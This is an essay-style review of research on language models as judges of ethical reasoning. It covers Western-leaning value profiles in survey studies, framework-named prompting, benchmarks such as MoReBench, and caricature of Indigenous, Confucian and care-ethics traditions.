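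During a ceremony in 2011, the spirits Reo's team consulted made its members aware that they hadn't involved young people enough. Reo sees young people both as future leaders who need professional and cultural experience and as teachers with knowledge of their own. This view supports Onyx's wish to study and also gives Onyx a reason to involve younger people in the project before leaving.

A reply along these lines might read: "Visit the people you work with before you answer the college, and don't bring an agenda. Tell the council yourself. Take your younger cousins out to the marsh this summer, so they know the work and can tell you what you've missed. Then stay in touch, even if next year's grant doesn't come through."

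The marsh also has a claim. Reo asks permission before he enters a wetland, and now sees this as a process of consent that requires deep listening. A judge should at least notice whether a reply addresses who will look after the marsh, but the judge shouldn't declare what the marsh wants. An Anishnaabe reader might find other faults in this reply, and Reo asks readers to correct his account of the teachings.

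### The harmony reply

Here is what a model might write if it had only the stereotype:

*The harmony reply:* Indigenous wisdom teaches that everything is connected. Onyx should listen to Mother Earth, walk in balance and trust that harmony with nature will show the way.

Lewis and colleagues would agree that everything is connected, and would add that Indigenous people have been saying so for millennia. But the reply names no people or place, suggests nobody for Onyx to talk to, and fits going and staying equally well. It would still score higher than the reply about the council and the cousins under a rubric that awarded points for mentioning land, balance and connection.

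A judge that relied on this stereotype, equating Indigenous thought with untouched wilderness, would wrongly mark down Reo's work on the marsh. His team opens up stretches of water within dense stands of the hybrid cattail, copying the habitat that muskrats make, and regards the muskrat as its teacher. At a workshop with members of the Bay Mills community, the researchers held ceremonies to speak to the cattail and ask permission to harvest and cook it.

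A judge that approved of any Indigenous harvest would also be wrong. Reo cites the Potawatomi writer Robin Kimmerer, who describes an "honorable harvest" in which people ask permission and listen for an answer before they take anything. So a useful test would present the same harvest with and without the request for permission, and check whether the judge's verdict changed.

### What teachers in Hawaiʻi feared and accepted

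Evidence about what people want from these models is scarce. For *I Would Never Trust Anything Western*, Mhasakar, Baker-Ramos and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15 educators and interviewed four, all from public schools in Hawaiʻi with Hawaiian-language immersion programmes. Many were Native Hawaiian. Others were Asian, White or Pacific Islander, and mostly described themselves as local. The researchers asked about seven themes, including cultural representation, control of data and the effect on teachers' work, and sorted the answers by theme. The study was about using models to prepare computer science lessons, not about using them as judges.

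Several teachers feared that models would misrepresent Hawaiian culture. One said that ChatGPT portrayed colonisation in a positive light, and worried that a whole generation might come to see its own culture that way. Another had to force a model to use Hawaiian terms and kept getting phrases like "in the lush tropical paradise of Hawai'i". A third feared that AI would get the culture wrong and still end up as "some kind of authority over it". That concern applies even more strongly to a model judge, because a grader has authority by design. Hēmi Whaanga, a Māori linguist, similarly warns in the position paper that AI could replace a people's understanding of themselves with a worldview that favours the coloniser. But Whaanga, Witehira and colleagues also describe, in *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence*, a research programme that designs AI from Indigenous knowledge systems.

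The interviews also show that authority over knowledge can be local. A teacher in rural Maui knows stories from across Hawaiʻi but mostly teaches those of the school's town. He learned them from his wife, who grew up there. A librarian explained that Western citation usually credits whoever wrote a story down, whereas a Hawaiian story includes where it came from and who passed it on. A rubric that rewarded "reliable published sources" could therefore credit the wrong person.

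Twelve of the 15 teachers would use an AI tool designed for Hawaiian immersion teaching and the other three were unsure, although the paper's title suggests a flat refusal. They wanted lesson plans and good Hawaiian language support, and individual teachers suggested illustrations for children's books and slides based on research papers. Most of all, they wanted more time, and one teacher said that building Hawaiian-based lessons with colleagues took about six weeks. Another, who had described AI as "scared" in the survey, was ready to try it by the time of his interview a few weeks later.

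The sample is small, four of the 15 participants had never used AI, and the 12 who said yes were imagining a tool made for them. Still, their answers suggest a distinction between a model that drafts material for a teacher to check and one that decides what is properly Hawaiian. Mhasakar and colleagues didn't ask about grading, so we can't tell how many of the 12 would accept a model as a judge.

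One technology teacher had some success by asking for answers "from an Indigenous Hawaiian epistemology", which is close to a framework prompt. The teacher found it strange to have to add this when already asking for a lesson in Hawaiian. One teacher's impression can't show whether such prompts make answers more faithful.

### Tests of stereotypes and speech

*FairI Tales* (2025) tested 14 models for bias about groups in India, including tribal peoples as well as castes, religions and regions. It used more than 20,000 scenario templates based on over 1,800 stereotype and bias topics that experts had checked. The models showed negative biases against marginalised groups and reinforced common stereotypes. One of the three tasks is called "judgment", but it tests fairness towards these groups, not the ability to reason from their ethics. A model could pass by treating everyone alike, even if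 it could not describe any tribe's obligations to its land. The result still matters for judging, because a model biased against tribal people may also give their arguments lower marks.

*Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues, 2025) discusses how to build better speech recognition for Indigenous Australians. More than 400 Indigenous languages existed in Australia before colonisation, and most are now extinct or critically endangered. Most Indigenous Australians speak Aboriginal English, a variety with its own grammar and manners. Even a system that transcribed it perfectly would contain no information about its speakers' ethics.

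The manners are relevant to judging, however. Hutchinson and colleagues report that Indigenous Australians tend to find direct questions awkward or offensive, and sometimes say yes to a non-Indigenous person without fully understanding the question, which linguists call gratuitous concurrence. Researchers have had more success with yarning, a form of group conversation and storytelling. A rubric that rewarded a reply for questioning Onyx directly might reward something that some communities consider rude. And a researcher who showed an Aboriginal elder a model's verdict and asked "Is this right?" might get a yes that didn't mean the elder agreed.

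## What values models show in surveys

A language model's answers can also depend on how someone asks the question. Researchers still ask models thousands of direct questions because this is an easy way to find out what values a model might bring to judging. They give the model a questionnaire written for people and compare its answers with human ones. The pattern of the model's answers is its value profile.

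Many of these studies use the World Values Survey, whose interviewers have asked people around the world about religion, politics, family and work since 1981. In one set of questions, people rate from 1 (never) to 10 (always) how justifiable they find divorce, abortion, cheating on taxes and so on. Other studies use the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire, or MFQ-2, in which people rate from 1 to 5 how well 36 statements describe them. It splits the Fairness foundation into Equality and Proportionality (rewarding people according to merit) and keeps the other four.

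A researcher can ask a model a survey question directly, which shows its default answer, or ask it how an average Nigerian would answer, which shows how it portrays Nigerians. A model's default answers could resemble a typical Dane's even if it predicts Nigerians' answers well.

### Correlation and distance

Suppose people in three countries rate divorce at 1, 2 and 3 on average, and a model predicts 2, 3 and 4. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (perfectly in step). Here it is 1, because the model has the order of the countries and the gaps between them right. But every prediction is one point too high, and Euclidean distance measures that error. It is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, which here is √3, or about 1.73.

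Now suppose a second model predicts 2 for all three countries. Its distance is √2, or about 1.41, so it is closer to the human answers than the first model, even though it predicts no difference between the countries. Its correlation can't be calculated because its answers don't vary. Correlation can therefore be high despite a constant bias, and a model can achieve a short distance without predicting any of the differences between countries.

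### The gap between Western and non-Western countries

*Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (2023) found that early models predicted the moral norms of rich Western countries more accurately than those of other countries. GPT-3's predictions correlated with the World Values Survey at only about 0.35 to 0.41.

*EvalMORAAL* tested 20 later models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and small versions of Qwen and DeepSeek. It used the World Values Survey and a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, which together covered 64 countries and 23 moral topics. The researchers prompted each model to act as a moral philosopher, recall a given country's norms about a topic, reason about whether the behaviour was acceptable in that culture, and give a score from −1 to 1. They averaged the scores from five attempts. Claude 3 Opus had the highest correlation with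 the World Values Survey, at 0.90. Across all the models, the average correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for non-Western ones, and it was lowest in Sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East.

Even the high correlations are less impressive than they look, because the researchers calculated them across country-topic pairs. A model could score quite well just by knowing that people nearly everywhere disapprove of terrorism more than of divorce. Scores also depend heavily on the survey. OpenAI's o1-mini came last of the 20 models on the World Values Survey, at 0.67, but reached 0.84 on the Pew survey. Qwen-2.5-7B, another of the weakest on the first survey, beat GPT-4 on the second. The researchers also counted people who declined to answer as neutral, which makes a country look more moderate on topics its people don't want to discuss.

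*EvalMORAAL* also had the models judge one another's reasoning as valid or invalid. Models whose reasoning the others approved of tended to match the World Values Survey better, with a correlation of 0.74, but the link with the Pew survey was weak enough to be due to chance. The judges saw the country or topic only if the reasoning mentioned it, so they had little basis for checking whether an argument about Nigeria was true of Nigerians, though they could check whether it was coherent.

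### Two studies with the MFQ-2

Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the MFQ-2 to small and large versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, 50 times for each of 19 cultural contexts. People's answers varied considerably between cultures, especially on Authority, Loyalty and Purity. The small Llama model's answers stayed near the middle. The small Mistral model's answers varied more, but differed from the human answers in a similar way for every country. Larger models weren't reliably closer to the human answers. Mistral's large version was much closer than its small one (a distance of 1.04 against 3.49), but Qwen's was further away (1.14 against 0.82).

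These distances are hard to interpret. Münker describes them as mean absolute differences, but the distance between Llama 3.3 70B and Japan is 4.335, and two answers on a scale from 1 to 5 can't be more than 4 apart. The distances may be totals over several foundations. The paper's list of foundations also differs from the MFQ-2's: it has a single Fairness foundation and adds Liberty. The figures are safer for comparing models than for measuring how many points a model was off.

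Münker concludes that the models flatten moral diversity, but his statistical test only partly supports this. For each of the 36 statements, he tested whether a model's answers differed between cultures by more than chance. The small Mistral model's answers differed significantly on only two statements, while the small Qwen model's differed on 34. Naming a culture clearly changed Qwen's answers, though the test couldn't show whether they changed in the right direction.

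In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) asked several versions of GPT how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a survey on moral concerns, and compared the predictions with the answers of about 90,000 people. The models overestimated moral concern in some Western countries, such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They also tended to overestimate Care and underestimate Purity, which resembles the rankings Neuman and colleagues collected, where Care was near the top and Purity was last.

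Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports that the researchers tested versions of GPT including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and ran similar tests on Llama and Gemini Pro. To find out whether using English explained the results, they surveyed 4,666 more people in nine countries in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations. The pattern also appeared with a different questionnaire, which treats morality as a set of strategies for cooperation, such as family loyalty, reciprocity and bravery.

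The main survey was online, so its respondents may be better educated and more connected to the rest of the world than other people in their countries, although the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Part of the gap may also come from how people use rating scales. If people in some countries are more likely to choose the top of the scale whatever the statement, a model that missed this habit would appear to underestimate their moral concern. A second questionnaire with rating scales wouldn't rule that out.

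A model judge that underestimates how much people in southern Africa care about Purity, or sanctity, might give too low a score to the reply that recommended a rite for Onyx's ancestors. This is a prediction from the survey results that nobody seems to have tested.

### Newer models

These studies used models that are now old. In the most recent comparison available, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B 101 questions based on the World Values Survey, for 13 combinations of language and country. Newer models have since overtaken all four.

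Wedgwood and colleagues asked every question in four ways. The first used the local language and didn't mention a country. The second said that the user was from a particular country, such as Kenya. The third told the model to answer as if it were from that country, and the fourth asked it to predict how someone from there would answer. They then measured whether each version brought the model's answers closer to the human answers than its default answers in English were.

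Prediction worked best for GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen. It reduced GPT-5.4's average gap from the human answers from 0.343 to 0.270, on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude's gap shrank only from 0.312 to 0.293, and telling it to answer as a Kenyan would have worked about as well. Changing the language alone left three of the four models slightly further from the human answers. No gap could fall to zero, because the researchers compared one answer from the model with the full range of human answers. If half the people in a country say yes and half say no, any single answer is on average 0.5 away from theirs.

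The biggest improvements were on questions about religion, such as how important God is in someone's life. Prediction helped most in countries including Egypt, Jordan, India, China and Kenya. It helped least in Britain, Canada and the United States, where the models needed smaller and more selective adjustments, and it made Qwen worse in all three. The models did badly on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated Indians' trust and failed to predict the unusually high trust that people report in China.

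Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that the models retrieve a coarse but useful picture of each culture. This is better than ignoring the country, but it should worry anyone who wants a model to judge faithfully. "Kenyans are religious" is a true generalisation that improves a survey score, but it could lead a model to caricature a particular Kenyan when judging that person's dilemma.

Using a local model doesn't obviously solve the problem. When the researchers asked for predictions, the answers from Jais, a model built for Arabic, moved further from the human answers in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, while those from all four larger models moved closer. Jais is small, though, so we can't tell from this comparison how a large model built for Arabic would do.

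### Where the tilt might come from

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that found five GPT models had values close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country brought the later versions' answers closer to the survey results for 71–81% of countries but didn't remove the Western default. An obvious explanation is that the models learned from a lot of Western text.

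Later training may add to the problem. Research presented in 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, found that models' errors about cultural norms tend to be worse after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Developers normally use instruction-tuned models as judges because a judge has to follow a rubric. The research also found that the errors are correlated with how the models represent ethics, but this doesn't show that a poor representation of ethics causes them, since both could come from the same gaps in the training text. Mohammad Atari, one of Zewail's co-authors, suspects that the training that makes chatbots polite and safe contributes to the problem, according to Dolan. That training often relies on Western reviewers.

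The Western tilt varies by topic. In *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that models' judgements on personal and bioethical matters cluster around the values of rich Western countries. The models judged offences against civic duty strictly almost everywhere, with little difference between countries, while their answers on political violence diverged. A single figure for how Western a model is would hide these differences. A model used as a judge might be fair about tax evasion but badly skewed about abortion.

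### An average person who doesn't exist

Developers could train a model on survey answers to correct the skew in its values. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, tried this with six small models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. They prompted each model to answer as particular people from 14 countries, given details such as their age, sex and education. Training brought every model closer to the real respondents' answers, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100.

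But training also made the models' imaginary people much more alike. Zhang and colleagues scored how much answers differed between people from different countries. Real respondents scored 37.9, the untrained models between 17.5 and 31.2, and every trained model below 11. One version of Gemma fell to 0.5, so its imaginary Nigerian, Russian and New Zealander gave practically the same answers.

A model can match individual people more often while losing the differences between them. Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a question and 40% answer no. A model that always answers yes matches a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. A model that answers yes 60% of the time and no 40% reproduces the population's split but matches a randomly chosen person only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A score based on individual matches therefore ranks the first model higher, even though it never gives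 the minority's answer.

*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) found that models tend to understate the moral differences between countries. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) examined disagreement within countries. It used cultural consensus theory, an anthropological method that estimates a group's shared answers and measures how strongly its members agree on them. The study applied this method to people in ten countries and to ten models answering as people from those countries, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama and Qwen.

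On religion, the models' shared answers matched the human ones at least 80% of the time, but the models agreed with one another more than the people did. On ethical values and norms, the models' shared answers matched only 34% of the time in ethnically diverse countries and 50% in more uniform ones, and the models agreed with one another less than the people did. These lower rates may be partly due to the questions, since exact matches are harder to get on a ten-point scale. Still, the results don't support the claim that models always exaggerate consensus.

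A faithful judge must show where people disagree. A model that has learned only the majority's answer in each country can't do this, even if its average looks good.

### Are the answers stable enough to mean anything?

Some researchers doubt that models have a value profile to measure. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that changing the format of survey questions, but not their meaning, often altered a model's answers by more than the real differences between human cultures. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, found that when PaLM, a Google model from 2022, was asked about the importance of religion, its answers changed with the wording. The four wordings included "How important is religion in your life?" and "How unimportant is religion in your life?"

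In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) shows that a researcher's technical choices can determine whether a model's answers seem close to those of American respondents. He tested four small models, including Mistral 7B, which he asked to explain its reasoning before answering. When he sampled its answers repeatedly, allowing some randomness, the average squared difference from American respondents was 0.022, about the same as between two Western countries. When he had the model always choose the most likely next word, the difference was 0.188, far more than the 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

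He also checked whether the models' answers fit together as people's do. People who want religion to play a larger role in society, for example, may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated these links for people and for models, and measured how far apart the two patterns were. Any two of the human populations he compared were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart. The version of Mistral that came so close to Americans' average answers was 1.62 away from Americans on this measure, because it combined opinions in ways that none of the human populations he compared did.

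The main reply to this criticism is that researchers can measure more carefully. Libovický, who doesn't recommend giving up on surveys, advises researchers to let the model reason first, collect dozens of samples and report several measures. Johnson asks each question in several wordings and averages the results. *EvalMORAAL* made five attempts per question, which is a step in this direction, but it used the same prompt each time, so it couldn't detect an effect of wording.

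However, averaging answers across different wordings can hide how unstable they are. If a model's answer flips when the question changes from "important" to "unimportant", the average may not describe how the model will behave in any single conversation. A judge grades each reply with one particular prompt, so we also need to know how much its grades vary with the wording.

Another reply is to look at a model's internal representations instead of its answers. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared how similarly models represent 43 countries internally with how similarly those countries answer the World Values Survey. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.52. Geographic distance alone gives 0.25, and whether two countries are in the same region gives 0.28, so the weakest result is no better than knowing the region. But the strongest is hard to dismiss as an accident of wording. Models do seem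 to have learned something about how values vary around the world, even if a single survey answer is a poor guide to it.

### What a value profile can tell us about a judge

The studies give fairly good evidence that models lean by default towards the values of rich Western countries. Different researchers have found similar results with different questionnaires and models, and Zewail and colleagues still found the lean when they changed the language. The exact figures are much less reliable. A judge given no ethical framework will probably favour answers that reflect these values, at least on personal matters such as abortion. How strongly this would affect its grades is unknown, because answering a questionnaire and grading a reply are different tasks.

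The surveys are much weaker evidence of whether a model can judge by one of the four traditions. In Münker's study the small Qwen model was only 0.38 away from South African respondents, less than half its average distance. That doesn't make it a good judge of Ubuntu, because the respondents needn't live by Ubuntu and the MFQ-2 has no question about what a community owes to a member who wants to leave. A Danish professor of Chinese philosophy may answer surveys like any other Dane and still grade essays on Mencius very well. A model with a Western profile might also judge well by a non-Western tradition, if it can set its defaults aside when asked.

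The label "Confucian" can be especially confusing here. Researchers often summarise the World Values Survey as a map with two dimensions, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a country's position depends on ten indicators, including the importance of God, national pride, respect for authority, signing petitions and attitudes to abortion. The map's makers call one group of East Asian countries "Confucian". This group lies towards the secular end, which on this map goes with *less* respect for authority. A model's answers could place it among these countries because they are secular and show little enthusiasm for signing petitions, without reflecting any view on when a son should remonstrate with his father.

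Surveys offer hardly anything to compare models with on care ethics and Indigenous ethics. Care ethics doesn't belong to a country, so no national average could represent it. Indigenous peoples are often small minorities in national samples. A model could match the average American's answers perfectly and still be wrong about the Lakota, whose answers would barely move that average.

A more useful survey would record how people who know a tradition judge cases like Onyx's, including their reasons and disagreements. Two models with the same value profile might then grade the sacrifice reply very differently.

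## What changes when a prompt names a framework

A developer who doesn't want a judge to rely on its default values can prompt it to use others, for example with "Grade this reply by Confucian role ethics". This instruction could change four things. The judge might use different vocabulary, such as "filial duty" instead of "family". It might raise new considerations, such as whether Onyx's parents are frail. It might give a consideration more weight, treating the parents' frailty as a strong reason to delay instead of a side issue. And it might reach a different verdict, giving the ambition reply a 3 instead of a 6.

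A model that caricatures a framework typically changes its vocabulary but not its verdict, or changes the verdict by a crude rule such as "Confucians obey their parents". An unchanged verdict isn't always a fault, though, because frameworks can agree. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, give the example of a Kantian and a utilitarian who both refuse to deceive a friend but disagree once a lie would save a life. Cases where the frameworks disagree reveal more about whether a judge is applying one of them.

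### What models do when nobody names a framework

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) had five recent models label the ethical framework behind each of their own answers. The options were: utilitarian, deontological, virtue ethics, care ethics, contractualist or other. At least 75% of the answers were labelled utilitarian or deontological. Gemini 3 Flash labelled about 59% of its answers utilitarian, while GPT-5.5 chose deontological more often than any other model did, for 41–45% of its answers. Care ethics was a minority label. These labels are self-descriptions, so they have the same weakness as the models' estimates of their own Kohlberg stages. An answer based on Ubuntu could only have gone under "other".

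Prompting a model in another language doesn't reliably make it judge by a different ethic. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models in six languages. One benchmark compared the models' answers with those native speakers had given to dilemmas in their own language. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

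The models' verdicts differed more between languages than their reasoning did. Farid and colleagues had a second model label the frameworks in the explanations from Qwen-3.5-27B, the most accurate model. Utilitarianism had the largest share in every language except Hindi, at 0.38 to 0.56. The Chinese explanations showed no clear emphasis on harmony or the collective. An expert checked 40 of the labels, but only in English and Hindi, so the Chinese result depends on the labelling model alone.

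Farid and colleagues also matched phrases in the answers of another model, OLMo-2, to its training data. Most of the matching documents were in the same language as the answer (about 89% for Chinese, among documents with a web address). They conclude that models can draw on local sources without adopting local moral ideas. If so, adding more Chinese text wouldn't necessarily make a model's judgments more Confucian. But the evidence is indirect, because the utilitarian pattern comes from a different model, Qwen, and a shared phrase doesn't show that a document influenced the verdict.

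### Does the name change more than the words?

*Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves framework names out of its prompts because a word like "utilitarian" might only trigger stock phrases like "maximize welfare".

Xu and Sun provide the best evidence that naming a framework can do more than that. They gave three small models dilemmas along with a neutral instruction, an instruction that named Kantian deontology or act utilitarianism, or an instruction that both named and defined one of them. A larger model then scored every answer for both frameworks. It gave marks for using the framework's standard, applying it to the situation and using it to support the conclusion, but none for mentioning the framework's name or reaching the expected verdict.

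Each score ran from 0 to 1. To measure how selective a prompt was, Xu and Sun subtracted the change in the rival framework's score from the change in the requested framework's score. For example, if a Kantian prompt raised the Kantian score by 0.5 and lowered the utilitarian score by 0.3, its selectivity would be 0.8. The measured selectivity was between about 0.75 and 1 in all three models. Naming a framework therefore changed which considerations the models used and how they used them, at least for the two theories that models already favour.

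The same paper also gives a reason for caution. Xu and Sun tried to produce the same effect by adding a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the models' internal activity, much as Tlaie had done with Gemma-2B. They built one vector from the difference between Kantian and neutral prompts, and another from the difference between utilitarian and neutral prompts. The two vectors changed both scores in much the same way, and sometimes produced word-for-word identical answers.

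The two vectors were similar because most of each one represented a general request to apply some ethical framework. The part that distinguished Kant from utilitarianism made up only 5–8% of a vector's squared length. That difference is evidently enough when the request comes as a prompt, since the prompts did separate the frameworks. But the similarity between the vectors suggests that an answer can improve simply because the prompt asks for philosophy. A study that compares prompts with and without the word "Ubuntu", as the Kenyon project did, could add a prompt that asks for "an ethical framework" without naming one. Any improvement that also appeared with this prompt wouldn't be due to the word "Ubuntu".

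### MoReBench and its five theories

*MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2025) contains the largest test of reasoning under named frameworks. The main benchmark has 1,000 moral dilemmas and 23,018 criteria written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically harmful to a good answer) to +3 (critically important). A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets. An answer scores 100 if it meets all the desirable criteria and none of the undesirable ones.

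Chiu and colleagues focused on the models' thinking traces, the text a reasoning model produces before its final answer. They tested 14 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, all now more than a year old. On average, the traces met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against one another.

A separate set of 150 dilemmas, 30 for each of five theories, tests whether models can reason within a given theory. The experts wrote their criteria from within the assigned theory.

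| Theory | Its test of an action, roughly | Models' score |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | Could everyone act on the same principle? | 65.9 on average |
| Act utilitarianism (Bentham) | Does it produce the most happiness? | 64.8 on average |
| Virtue ethics (Aristotle) | Would a person of good character do it? | 58.0 on average |
| Contractarianism (Gauthier) | Would self-interested people agree to rules that allow it? | 56.7 on average |
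| Contractualism (Scanlon) | Could anyone reasonably reject the principle behind it? | 41.3 to 72.0, depending on the model |

All five theories are Western, and even care ethics is missing. About 83% of the experts on the project came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and none came from Africa or China.

Chiu and colleagues suggest that models do better with Kant and Bentham because academic writing discusses them more, or because of how developers train models. If the amount of text matters this much, Ubuntu should be harder still. However, each theory was tested with its own dilemmas and criteria, so the roughly nine-point gap between Kant and Gauthier might only mean that the criteria for Gauthier were stricter.

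The gaps between models are larger but also hard to interpret. On virtue ethics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9 and Qwen3-235B scored 74.7. But Qwen's developers publish its full thinking trace while Google provides only a summary, and a longer text has more chances to meet a criterion.

### Were the criteria too strict?

Zhu and Lazar think the main benchmark makes models look worse at moral reasoning than they are. Besides the gap between the models' rubrics and their answers, they point to faults in the philosophers' criteria. Under the benchmark's instructions, a criterion should fit most good answers, not just one line of argument, but 44% of the criteria Zhu and Lazar checked were too specific to meet this standard. After GPT-5.4 rewrote these and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

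Every model gained between 17 and 21 points. Zhu and Lazar didn't rewrite the criteria for the five theories, but their result makes the nine-point gap between Kant and Gauthier look even less secure. If the wording of criteria can shift every model's score by at least 17 points, it could easily account for that gap.

Chiu and colleagues also collected some evidence for this reply. They asked experts to write high-quality reasoning about 30 of the dilemmas, in around 500 words each, and scored it with the same formula. Two groups of experts, arguing for opposite conclusions, averaged 0.53 and 0.55. If a perfect score is 1, as the formula implies, even good human reasoning falls well short of it.

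But general criteria are also easier to meet. After the criteria were rewritten, Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Either the small model reasons about morality almost as well as the large one, or the new criteria no longer separate good answers from adequate ones.

Much of a relational tradition's content may be in the specific criteria. A strict criterion for Onyx under Metz's theory might be "asks what the neighbours will do to help Onyx study". But the sacrifice reply would pass a more general version, "considers Onyx's relationship with the community".

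Across 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 considerations that were in the models' rubrics but not the philosophers', summed over 11 models, and 2,542 that were only in the philosophers'. Almost half of the models' additions were about practical wisdom or how to frame the problem. The counts for role obligations were nearly equal, at 173 for the models and 176 for the philosophers. So the models' greater breadth didn't extend to the duties of a daughter or a project member, which a Confucian judge would need to consider.

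### Letting the model choose its theories

In *MET*, Lee and colleagues let the model pick several grounds from their menu of 37 before it reasoned about a dilemma. They tested this in six languages, with dilemmas in which the right answer depends on a character's stated values. The menu alone did not change the average score of their main model, Qwen3-4B, which stayed at about 58.8.

They then trained the model on its own reasoning, using only the examples that reached the right answer. The average rose to 62.8. The gain over the original model was 6.6 points in Korean, 4.8 in Hindi, 4.5 in Chinese, 3.0 in English and Spanish, and 2.0 in Malay. A trained model without the menu scored 61.4, so most of the improvement came from the training, and choosing theories added about 1.4 points.

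The larger Qwen3-8B gained 12.9 points in Malay and lost 2.7 in Korean, almost the reverse of the smaller model's pattern. This makes it risky to explain a gain in one language by the culture of its speakers.

The menu's eight ethical theories include care ethics, with a fair short description that mentions relationships and dependency. Ubuntu, Confucian role ethics and Indigenous thought are absent. Despite its name, the ground "relation-based authority" is not a substitute, because its description instructs the model to justify its conclusion by shared commitments and to emphasise collective endorsement over objective truth. This ground helped most in Spanish, adding 11.8 points. Lee and colleagues link the gain to *familismo*, the importance of close family ties in Latin American cultures, but that explanation is speculative because the description doesn't mention families.

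Even when the model had chosen a set of theories, it often ignored some of them. Annotators read 20 examples in each of three languages. Before training, the model used 52% of its selected grounds in English and only 32% in Chinese. Training raised these to 61% and 37%. Lee and colleagues caution that a model can use a ground without weighing it against the others, and they found cases where the model mentioned more grounds without reconciling them.

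### Training that changes the style of an argument

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried rewarding a small Gemma model for arguing well within a framework. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Pride and Prejudice*, and used a logic program to check that no action could fulfil both competing duties. The model argued each dilemma under Kantian deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory. For each prompt, it wrote eight answers, compared them in pairs, and received a reward based on which arguments it had judged better.

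After training, the model gave steadier verdicts on a separate set of ambiguous dilemmas. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. Its moral judgement didn't improve, however, and its accuracy with the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

The trained model also became a less consistent judge. When it compared arguments written by people, reversing their order changed its preference in 38.5% of cases, up from 29.9% before training. A developer who tested only its answers to dilemmas might wrongly conclude that it had become a more reliable judge.

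De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then examined how the model's style had changed, using features such as sentence length, bullet points and words like "must" and "because". Of these features, 86% changed in the same direction under all five frameworks. "Must" and "should" became more common under every framework, rising by 24% under Kantian prompts and 49% under care ethics. The model used fewer Kantian terms when arguing as a Kantian, so the changes didn't simply reflect a move toward Kantian ethics. The researchers describe the change as "a register, not an ethical doctrine".

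The 86% figure describes the direction in which training pushed the model's style, not how similar the care ethics and Kantian answers were or whether they recommended the same actions. Nobody checked whether the care ethics arguments were faithful. The result shows that a model can learn to sound more authoritative in every framework at once. An authoritative style suits care ethics especially poorly, because Gilligan defended Amy's "it depends" as serious moral reasoning.

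### Measuring caricature

Researchers have tried to measure caricature in models' responses to persona prompts, which tell a model to speak as a certain kind of person. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, define caricature as answers that are distinguishable from those of an unspecified "person" and that exaggerate the persona's defining traits at the expense of the topic. Being distinguishable is not a fault in itself, since people from different groups often have different opinions.

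They test distinctiveness by measuring how well a simple program can tell the two sets of answers apart. To measure exaggeration, they also have the model write as the persona without a topic. They find the words typical of this text and the words typical of an ordinary answer about the topic, and use the two groups of words to define a scale. An answer's position on that scale is its exaggeration score, where 0 is the ordinary answer and 1 is the persona with no topic.

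GPT-4 was especially prone to caricature when it simulated political and marginalised groups, and when it answered on general, uncontroversial topics. When it wrote about computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, it focused on identity. *Shachi* (2025), a later toolkit for simulating groups of people, includes a reproduction of the caricature measure with GPT-3.5.

The same method would work for frameworks. A researcher would collect a model's ordinary verdicts on Onyx, its verdicts "by Ubuntu", and its general descriptions of Ubuntu. Suppose their average positions on the line before rescaling are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The exaggeration score is then (0.4 − 0.1) / (0.5 − 0.1), or 0.75, so the Ubuntu verdicts are much closer to the general descriptions of Ubuntu than to the ordinary verdicts on Onyx.

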